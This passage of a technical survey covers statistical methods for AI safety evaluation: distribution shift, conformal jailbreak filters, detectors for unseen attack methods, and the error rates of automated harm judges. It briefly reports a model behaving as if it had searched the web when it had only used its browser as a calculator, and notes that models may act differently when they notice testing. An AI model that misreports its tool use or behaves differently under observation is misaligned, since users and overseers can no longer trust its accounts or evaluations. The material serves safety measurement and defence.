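### Three kinds of shift

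Let x be what the evaluator records about a prompt, and let y be the label, such as whether the output is harmful. In the label shift example below, y is whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of prompt is, P(x) | The chance of each label for a given prompt, P(y given x) | Users ask far more medical questions than the test contained |
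| Label shift | How common each label is, P(y) | What the cases with each label look like, P(x given y) | Jailbreaks become rarer or more common but use the same tricks |
| Concept shift | The chance of each label for a given prompt, P(y given x) | Possibly the prompts themselves | The developer gives the model a web browser, and it answers the same requests differently |

Label shift is especially important for filters that flag suspicious prompts. Suppose a filter catches 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. In a test where half the prompts are jailbreaks, about 99% of its flags are correct. If only one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak in real use, about 8% of its flags are correct, even though it still catches 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts.

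An evaluator can look for covariate shift without labels by comparing test prompts with prompts from real use. Concept shift may not be visible in the prompts, so detecting it requires scored outputs from the new conditions.

### Reweighting the test results

If only the mix of prompts has changed, the evaluator can correct the failure rate without running a new test. Let p(x) be the share of prompt x in the test, q(x) its share in real use, and h(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The failure rate in use is:

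Σ q(x) h(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test's own mix of prompts, with each prompt weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The evaluator can estimate it from n test records as (1/n) Σ w(x_i) y_i. This method is called importance weighting, and it uses the same identity as the importance sampling of model answers described earlier.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 90% are ordinary and 10% are hard. The model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 5% of hard ones, so its expected failure rate in the test is 0.59%. If the two types are equally common in real use, each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each hard one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted failure rate is 2.55%, more than four times the rate in the test.

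Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few records now count for much more than the rest. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360 records. This is too optimistic because the formula assumes that outcomes vary equally among records with high and low weights, but nearly all the failures occur among the hard prompts. The actual standard error is 1.1 percentage points, the same as for about 210 independent records. With five failures in 100 hard prompts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate on hard prompts runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

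An evaluator who expects the mix to change can avoid most of this loss by testing more hard prompts from the start. With 500 prompts of each type, the total number of prompts stays the same and the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

The evaluator has to estimate the weights. One way is to sort a sample of real prompts into the same types as the test prompts and count how many fall into each type. Another is to train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from real ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier assigns a prompt probability c of coming from real use, the prompt's weight is c/(1 − c). The better the classifier can tell the two sets apart, the more extreme the weights and the fewer records effectively contribute to the estimate.

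### Prompts that the test didn't cover

If a kind of prompt never appears in the test, p(x) is zero and no weighting of the test results can correct for the missing prompts. Suppose 2% of real use resembles nothing in the test, and the model fails on 0.1% of everything else. The overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × r, where r is the unknown failure rate on the unfamiliar prompts. Since r can be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall rate can range from about 0.1% to 2.1%.

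Testing the model on a hundred prompts drawn at random from the unfamiliar 2% would narrow this range. If the model passed all of them, the one-sided 95% upper limit on r would be 3.0%, and the upper end of the overall range would fall from 2.1% to about 0.16%. Adding a million more test prompts of the familiar kinds wouldn't narrow the range.

For AI agents, the evaluator may not know what mix of tasks to expect in use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when it was designed, so there is no fixed distribution of demands over which to average a failure rate. An evaluator can still report the rate for a stated mix of tasks, but readers have to judge how closely that mix resembles their own use.

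Weighting also relies on h(x) staying the same. If a new system prompt doubles the failure rate on every kind of request, the weighted estimate will be half the true rate even with perfect weights.

### Bounds on the worst case

An evaluator who doesn't know how use will differ from the test can instead define a set of possible shifts and report the highest failure rate among them. For example, the set might contain every mix of prompts in which no type is more than Γ times as common as in the test. The worst mix makes the types on which the model fails most Γ times as common. Its failure rate is the average failure probability among the worst 1/Γ of test prompts, which is the tail value at risk (TVaR) of the failure probabilities.

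In the example with ordinary and hard prompts, the worst-case failure rate is 1.08% for Γ = 2, 2.55% for Γ = 5 and 5% for Γ = 10. These figures assume that only the mix of the two types changes. If some hard prompts always cause a failure and others never do, a shift towards those that do could raise the failure rate further, and the bound for Γ = 10 would be 5.9%, ten times the test rate.

Another common family uses total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. If the distance between the test records and the records from real use is at most ε, the failure rate can rise by at most ε. With a tested rate of 0.1% and ε = 2%, the worst case is 2.1%. Unlike the limit on Γ, this family allows prompts that the test lacked, and it covers concept shift if the distance is measured over outcomes as well as prompts.

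The evaluator can't determine from the test data how large Γ or ε should be. They can estimate it from how much the mix of prompts changed between earlier releases, adding a margin for larger changes in future. They can also calculate how much the mix would have to change to alter the decision. If a developer requires a failure rate below 1%, the example model meets the requirement as long as hard prompts make up less than 18% of use. If the failure rate on hard prompts is at its upper limit of 11.3%, that threshold falls to 8%. After release, the developer can check the share of hard prompts by classifying prompts, without scoring any outputs.

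### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any score into a decision rule with a guaranteed error rate, provided that the new records resemble the old ones in a specific sense. Suppose a developer wants a filter that misses at most 5% of jailbreaks. A classifier gives each of 99 known jailbreaks, the calibration set, a score that is higher for more suspicious prompts. The filter then gives each new prompt a p-value:

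p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / 100

The filter flags any prompt with a p-value above 5%. A new jailbreak from the same population is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the filter misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 5%, however poor the classifier is, though a poor classifier makes the filter flag more harmless prompts.

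The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the 100 records would be the same in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this requirement, but a jailbreak made with a new method isn't exchangeable with the old ones. Even with exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average. A filter could miss 2% of common jailbreaks and 32% of a type that makes up a tenth of the total, and miss 5% overall.

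*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to changes in the mix of prompts. The filter adds up the weights q(x)/p(x) of the calibration prompts instead of counting them, and includes the weight of the new prompt. Suppose the 99 jailbreaks consist of 90 plain requests with a weight of 5/9 and nine disguised ones with a weight of 5. A new disguised prompt supplies 5 of the total weight of 100, so its p-value is at least 5%. The filter can let it through only if it scores below all 99 calibration prompts. If its weight were 20, the filter would have to flag it whatever its score. The method is therefore strictest for the prompts with the least evidence. The guarantee holds only if the weights are right and there is no concept shift.

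Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, instead limit how much coverage a shift can cost:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d(Z, Z^i)

Here α is the intended error rate, d is the total variation distance, Z is the sequence of calibration records followed by the new record, and Z^i is the same sequence with record i and the new record swapped. The weights w̃_i are fixed in advance, for instance by the age of each record, and add up to slightly less than 1. For independent records, d(Z, Z^i) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of record i and the new record.

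If every calibration record comes from a distribution 2% away from the new one, the filter might miss up to about 9% of jailbreaks instead of 5%. Giving more weight to recent records can help. Suppose half the records are recent and 1% away, and the rest are old and 10% away. With equal weights, the miss rate could rise by up to about 11 percentage points, but with 90% of the weight on the recent half, it could rise by only about 4. The evaluator rarely knows these distances, so the bound mainly shows how large a shift the filter could tolerate. For an entirely new attack method, the distance may be close to 100%, in which case the bound provides no guarantee.

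### Leaving out whole sources

Evaluators can simulate the arrival of a new data source by leaving an entire existing source out of the calibration set. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this with eleven attack methods, leaving out one at a time and testing whether a detector can identify when a stream of attack prompts no longer comes from any method in the calibration set. The 330 test configurations cover four target models, two sets of harmful requests and several random splits of the data.

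Their detector, Persist-3, measures how far the target model's internal representation of each prompt lies from those of every known attack method, and converts the distances into conformal p-values. For each known method, it averages −log p over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these averages stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. It uses the smallest because prompts from one known method will naturally produce high averages for the others.

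In streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unseen method halfway, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches. A second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. When Qian and colleagues divided the same data differently and tested Persist-3 on 2,425 shorter streams, it raised ten false alarms. Detection depended almost entirely on how different the new method was from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. A new attack that resembles a known one in the model's representations is therefore likely to go undetected.

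The 95% interval for Persist-3's detection rate runs from 33.5% to 62.7%. If the roughly 1,800 streams with a switch were independent, it would run only from about 43.5% to 48.1%. Qian and colleagues get the wider interval by resampling attack methods instead of individual prompts or streams. This suits the estimand, which is performance on an unseen attack method. The study contains only eleven attack methods, and the same prompts recur in many streams. More prompts from the same methods would add almost no information about a twelfth. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because eleven is a small number of clusters.

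*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies the same idea to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one.

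With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which trains and tests on different prompts from the same datasets. When each dataset in turn was held out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs the classifier ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Much of the gap probably arises because the classifiers learn to recognise datasets. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies a prompt as an email from the Enron company, for example, also shows whether it is malicious. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin still found a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap.

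Pooling scores from separately trained classifiers may exaggerate the fall in AUC, because their scores may not be on the same scale. Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't have this problem, and it still fell by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets. Fomin also reweighted the training examples, but this didn't close the gap. This is unsurprising when datasets are so easy to tell apart, because few training examples resemble the missing dataset and could receive more weight.

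A dataset held out of training is only a stand-in for real traffic. It may differ from the training data more than next month's prompts will, or less than next year's attacks will. Qian and colleagues cite Piet and co-authors (2025), who found that jailbreak detectors became substantially worse as attacks evolved.

### Forecasts compared with real traffic

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which can compare its forecasts with its models' behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then measured the rates of 20 kinds of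 misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic.

They compared this replay method with Challenging Prompts, a conventional OpenAI test of real prompts on which models had previously misbehaved. Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next. Where both methods applied, replay correctly predicted the direction of these changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts, which is little better than chance. One likely reason is that selecting prompts on which an older model failed distorts the comparison between that model and its successor.

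Replay did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as in the previous release. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and replay was more accurate for eight of those. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, but could use replay mainly as a warning that a rate has changed.

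Its largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues made two comparisons:

1. They replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its real rate. The prompts are from the same traffic, so the gap mostly reflects differences between the replay software and the live system, including how tools respond.
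2. They compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' conversations with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2. The model and software are the same, so the gap reflects the change in prompts.

The replay software caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in prompts is a covariate shift, which weighting could partly correct. The software mismatch behaves like a concept shift, because the same conversation leads to different behaviour in replay than in the live system. No reweighting of conversations would therefore have corrected the forecast for calculator hacking. The factor of 2.5 is a rough guide to how much changes in traffic alone might affect failure rates between similar releases, though a new product or a new group of users could cause a much larger shift.

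Williams and colleagues think they can fix much of the software problem. In a further experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a language model simulated tool responses. When another model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator received aids such as a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. That is good evidence of realism, but a simulation that is hard to tell from real sessions can still give the wrong rate for a rare failure.

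Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. Old public data is therefore useful for a rough estimate but a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

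These results all come from OpenAI's study of its own models. The study excludes conversations with business customers, conversations through other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those uses. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but made them with software they had updated after the release. The other forecasts were retrospective. The design still has a major advantage over most safety tests because its forecasts can be publicly shown to be wrong. It also gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested, which matters if models behave differently when they notice.

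### Rephrased prompts and broader shifts

A cheaper and more common check is to reword the test prompts. Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness as:

R_prompt = min(accuracy on rephrased prompts / accuracy on original prompts, 1)

The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general assistance tasks and 26 customer service tasks. For each task, they had GPT-4o write five versions in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same meaning. The score is the completion rate on the rephrased tasks divided by the rate on the originals, so an agent that completes 60% of the originals and 54% of the rephrased tasks scores 0.9. Most models were robust to simulated tool failures and changes of data format, but robustness to rewording varied substantially.

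Rewording can matter a great deal for safety too, as Angell and colleagues found with harmful requests. Because rewording keeps the task the same, a clear fall in accuracy must come from the model's sensitivity to wording, whereas a fall between datasets could also come from harder tasks.

But the formula can hide that sensitivity. If rewording causes failures on a tenth of the tasks and successes on another tenth, accuracy doesn't change and the score is a perfect 1. Reporting the share of tasks whose result changes would reveal this, as long as the evaluator also repeats the original prompts to see how often results change by chance.

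Testing with reworded requests also leaves most kinds of shift untested, such as a change of topic, an unfamiliar method of attack or a long conversation. Rabanser and colleagues describe rephrasing as a first step and say that a fuller test should include changes in tools, the layout of the agent's environment and patterns of user interaction. Their own tests of changed data formats cover a small part of this list. An evaluator can cover more by leaving out whole topics, tools or groups of users in turn, as Fomin does with datasets, and reporting the worst result alongside the average.

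## Correcting for an automated judge whose errors change

In most large tests, an automated judge decides which outputs are harmful, and its mistakes bias the measured failure rate even when the test prompts match real use. An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for this bias, but the judge's error rates, like a model's failure rate, can change with conditions.

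### The corrected rate

Three quantities describe a judge's accuracy:

- Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the judge passes as safe.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful.

If θ is the true harmful rate, the judge correctly flags some of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags some of the harmless ones:

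observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. The correction requires J to be above 0.

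Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of outputs. The corrected rate is 0.07/0.85, or 8.2%. If an attack produces odd text that lowers the specificity to 0.90, the same 12% corresponds to a true rate of 0.02/0.80, or 2.5%. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs in each case.

| | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 82 | 25 |
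| Harmful and flagged | 74 | 22 |
| Harmless but flagged | 46 | 98 |
| Precision | 62% | 19% |

An evaluator who still assumes a specificity of 0.95 in the second case will report 8.2%, which is 5.7 points too high. In general, if the true specificity is d lower than the assumed one, the corrected rate is too high by (1 − θ)d/J, where J is the value the evaluator assumed. The same d therefore causes a larger error with a weaker judge, because J is smaller.

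The correction is also of limited use when harm is very rare. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags about 5% of the outputs of a perfectly safe model. If it flags only 4%, the formula gives a harm rate of −1.2%, and the evaluator can report little more than an upper limit.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled, so both estimates have sampling errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include these errors in the variance of the corrected rate:

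variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged outputs, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people labelled.

In the first example, suppose the judge scored 1,000 outputs and people labelled 100 harmless and 100 harmful ones. The standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 13.5%. Treating the judge's error rates as exact would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 5.9% to 10.6%.

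The specificity estimate contributes 78% of this variance and the sensitivity estimate about 1%, because most outputs are harmless. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between harmless and harmful outputs. Here it allocates about 168 labels to harmless outputs and 32 to harmful ones, which cuts the standard error to 2.2 points.

They tested their interval, which includes slight adjustments for small samples, in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at each of the 21 values they tried for that rate. An interval computed from the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of those values.

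A bootstrap can serve the same purpose when outputs come in clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies one to a judge that decided whether comments from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar labelled pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of 10,000 rounds resampled whole papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rate. Like the formula, this method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled pairs.

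### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label outputs anyway, an evaluator could simply report the harmful rate among those labels. Lee and colleagues show that this is often more precise than correcting the judge. If a judge labels a very large number of outputs and is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless ones, the correction is more precise only when the true harmful rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

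Prediction-powered inference uses both sources. It starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it for how typical the labelled sample looks to the judge:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the labelled outputs)

Suppose people label 500 random outputs and find 9% harmful, while the judge flags 13% of those 500 and 12% of 10,000 others. The labelled sample probably contains slightly too many harmful outputs. With λ = 1, the estimate is 9% + 12% − 13% = 8%. The judge's false positives largely cancel out because they raise both the 12% and the 13%.

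*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on several real datasets. In every case, an interval that treated the machine's predictions as true labels missed the true value. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the weight λ and a way to choose it from the data. When λ = 0, the estimate does not use the judge's predictions, and λ should be higher for a better judge.

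The next table compares standard errors when the true rate is 8.2%, the judge has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, humans have labelled 200 random outputs, and judge labels are unlimited.

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.9 |
| Corrected judge rate | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (0.61) | 1.4 |

Getting from 1.9 to 1.4 points with human labels alone would take about 410 labels, so the judge roughly halves the labelling work.

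Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample from the population that the evaluator is reporting on. If people had instead labelled a set in which half the outputs were harmful, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give 14.5% in this example, while the corrected judge rate would still be 8.2%. The corrected judge rate remains valid when harm becomes more or less common, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay constant. If an attack changes the judge's error rates, old labels can bias both estimates.

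### Comparing two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which an evaluator would be wrong to assume that a judge is equally accurate on two models. The test used exam questions with known answers, so the true difference between the models was known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

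| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error and ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. Only prediction-powered inference ranked the right model first, but its interval excluded the true lead. With a judge this poor, collecting more human labels is a better use of effort than changing the formula.

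Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. Finding no clear difference isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for both models. On maths questions, the models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

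### False positives over many attempts

False positives accumulate when one flagged output is enough to count a request as broken. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one in N attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or 63% for 100 attempts. An attack that never works would then have a reported ASR of 63%. The figure is lower if false positives are concentrated on a few requests.

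Keeping the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 attempts requires a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless output in 2,000. To confirm that a judge is this accurate, it would have to make no errors on nearly 6,000 outputs that people had labelled harmless. Having people read the flagged outputs is usually much less work. With 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, a judge with a 1% error rate produces about 100 false positives to read.

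*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the measured success rate of repeating unchanged requests depends on the scoring rule. The rate was 100% with a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model using a scoring rubric, and 42% in an informal manual review. Repeated attempts can also increase an attack's true success rate, so not every extra success is an error.

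### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

The largest human check of judges on attack outputs comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They took 100 random requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, and attacked four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: two Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B. They used five attacks, GCG and these four:

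- Direct prompting sends the unchanged request and samples several answers.
- GCG-REINFORCE runs a search like GCG's but uses a judge's scores to guide it.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the request's characters, samples up to 10,000 answers and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful.

StrongREJECT, a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, first screened the outputs. People then labelled 6,642 outputs that had scored above 0.5, using a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Labels of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

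Attacks and models were compared on a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful and half harmless. Many of the judges' accuracy figures were close to 50%. For example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama's outputs from direct prompting and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUC on Llama's outputs was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, and guessing gives 0.5.

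Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In their example, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest, which suggests that much of its apparent success came from sampling until the judge made a mistake.

It is more certain that the old ranking is wrong than that the new one is right. Multiplying by precision suits an evaluation that stops at the first flagged output. If 22% of flagged outputs are harmful and an attack yields ten of them for one request, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%, assuming independence. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar calculation and recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request. Best-of-N can produce many flagged outputs, so its rank depends on how many of them the evaluation counts. Multiplying by precision also leaves out any harmful outputs that the judge missed.

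A panel of judges did not solve the problem. On several requests, the judges agreed almost perfectly but were consistently wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge was usually wrong too, so a majority vote won't reliably remove the errors.

They also propose a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. This makes scoring more reliable but changes the estimand, because an attack's ASR may differ on requests that are harder to judge.

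### What the near-chance accuracy describes

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges are on average only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial tests. Most outputs of an attack are refusals or irrelevant text, but people labelled only the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the conclusion applies only to those.

Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs, of which StrongREJECT passes 9,500 and flags 500. The 9,500 are all harmless, while the 500 include 110 harmful outputs and 390 harmless ones. A second judge passes all of the 9,500 and guesses at random on the 500. It classifies about 97.5% of all outputs correctly, but only about half of the 500 that people would have labelled.

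This criticism weakens the headline claim more than the practical warning. The second judge flags 250 outputs, of which 55 are harmful, so the reported harmful rate is 2.5% when the true rate is 1.1%. A judge can achieve high overall accuracy almost entirely by classifying easy refusals correctly, while the reported rate depends on how it classifies the difficult outputs.

Balancing the classes also affects the result, because a judge that flags every output is then right 50% of the time. StrongREJECT had flagged the whole sample, so any judge that works similarly will also flag most of it and score near 50%. Selecting only flagged outputs can also lower the AUC, because it removes the outputs that similar judges most easily recognise as harmless.

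Several numbers in the March 2026 version of the study conflict. It gives the total number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is correct if the sizes of the two batches, 2,370 and 4,272, are correct, and it matches the abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* on the ICML 2026 conference website. The study describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is about 22% of the total and 5,205 is about 78%. The counts are probably right, because the study also reports that outputs become less common as the harm score rises. It refers to both four and five attacks but lists five, and it gives the average accuracy before selecting the 41 easiest requests as both 57% and 53%.

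If 22% is the correct share of harmful outputs, about four in five of the StrongREJECT flags in the sample were false. The most common human label was 1, the level for explicit refusals, which is surprising because StrongREJECT is meant to give refusals a score of zero. People may have given incoherent text this label, the lowest score, because the scale has no level for it. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful, which is reassuring, though 90 labels is a small check.

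### Earlier and later validations

HarmBench's classifier looked much better when people first checked it. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) selected 600 outputs from all their models and attacks, including both outputs the classifier had labelled positive and outputs it had labelled negative. On 596 of these, Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured an accuracy of 90.1%, a precision of 83.5% and a sensitivity of 97.4%.

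This sample covers many attacks and, unlike the Coin Flip sample, includes outputs that the judge passed. But choosing outputs by the judge's verdict distorts the error rates here too. Gao's figures imply the following counts:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 263 | 52 |
| Classifier passed | 7 | 274 |

Sensitivity is 263/270, or 97%, and specificity is 274/326, or 84%. Suppose the classifier flags only 10% of the outputs in a new test, while the error rate among flagged outputs and the error rate among passed outputs both stay the same as in the table. Of 10,000 outputs, it flags 1,000, including 835 harmful ones, and passes 9,000, including 224 harmful ones. Its sensitivity falls to 79% and its specificity rises to 98%. The validation sample therefore overstates the classifier's sensitivity in that test and understates its specificity.

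An evaluator can correct this distortion by weighting each labelled output by the inverse of its probability of selection. However, no weighting can recover sensitivity from the Coin Flip labels, because outputs that StrongREJECT passed could not be selected.

More recent evidence also suggests that near-chance accuracy is not typical. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 outputs, including refusals, from five attacks on four models. StrongREJECT was 89.5% accurate and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The best judge, JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, reached 92.3%.

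Refusals don't explain all of this success. Mu's second dataset had no refusals among its 330 outputs, which came from eight attacks on GPT-4o mini. StrongREJECT was 93.0% accurate on it, compared with 78% for always answering "harmless". Mu ran StrongREJECT's scoring rubric on a 27-billion-parameter model, whereas Schwinn and colleagues used a version fine-tuned for scoring. The attacks and target models also differed, so both results can be correct for their own data.

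Even a good judge can be too inaccurate for scoring repeated attempts. JADES wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless outputs in Mu's second dataset. At that rate, if 100 independent attempts each drew a similar harmless answer, there would be a 98% chance of at least one false success.

Other studies confirm that a judge's accuracy varies with its underlying language model and with the outputs it scores. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the average error of StrongREJECT's rubric against human scores was 0.24 with one model and 0.39 with another. *Know Thy Judge* reports that changes such as a different writing style can raise the share of harmful outputs a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points.

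### Which outputs people should label

The human-labelled sample should come from the same attacks and models as the reported result, and it should include outputs that the judge passed as safe. Evaluators can still label a larger share of the flagged outputs, as long as they record how they chose which outputs to label. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI system, over-sampled conversations that a classifier had rated severe, because such cases are rare. Evaluators have to reweight the raw accuracy from such a sample to estimate accuracy across all conversations.

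For a rate per output, the evaluator can label a random sample from each group and combine the results:

harmful rate = flagged share × harmful share of flagged outputs + passed share × harmful share of passed outputs

Suppose the judge flags 12% of an attack's outputs. People label 100 flagged outputs and find 62 harmful, then label 100 passed outputs and find one harmful. The estimated rate of harmful outputs is 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 1%, or 8.3%. For one harmful output in 100, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.03% to 5.4%, so harmful outputs that the judge missed could add between almost nothing and 4.8 percentage points to the overall rate. In this case, the evaluator should take most further labels from outputs that the judge passed.

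When an attack makes many attempts per request, people should check the flagged outputs for each request until they find a harmful one or have checked them all. They should also label a sample of the requests on which the judge flagged nothing.

Each new attack or model requires new human labels to check the judge. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which tests how well classifiers detect hateful text written by language models, repeated this check for new models. Its judge had agreed with people on 86.4% of an older dataset, and it agreed with them on 87.6% of a new sample, made up of 100 random outputs from each of nine new models. With only 100 labels, the margin of error for a single model is about six points, so comparing two similar models would take several hundred labels for each.

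## Measuring attack success when the attacker chooses the inputs

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic is an average over the prompts users happen to send. Attackers instead try one wording after another and keep the ones that work, so the failure rate among their prompts depends on their skill and how long they searched. Reweighting can't turn that rate into a failure rate for ordinary use, because the attackers' mix of prompts changes whenever the model does.

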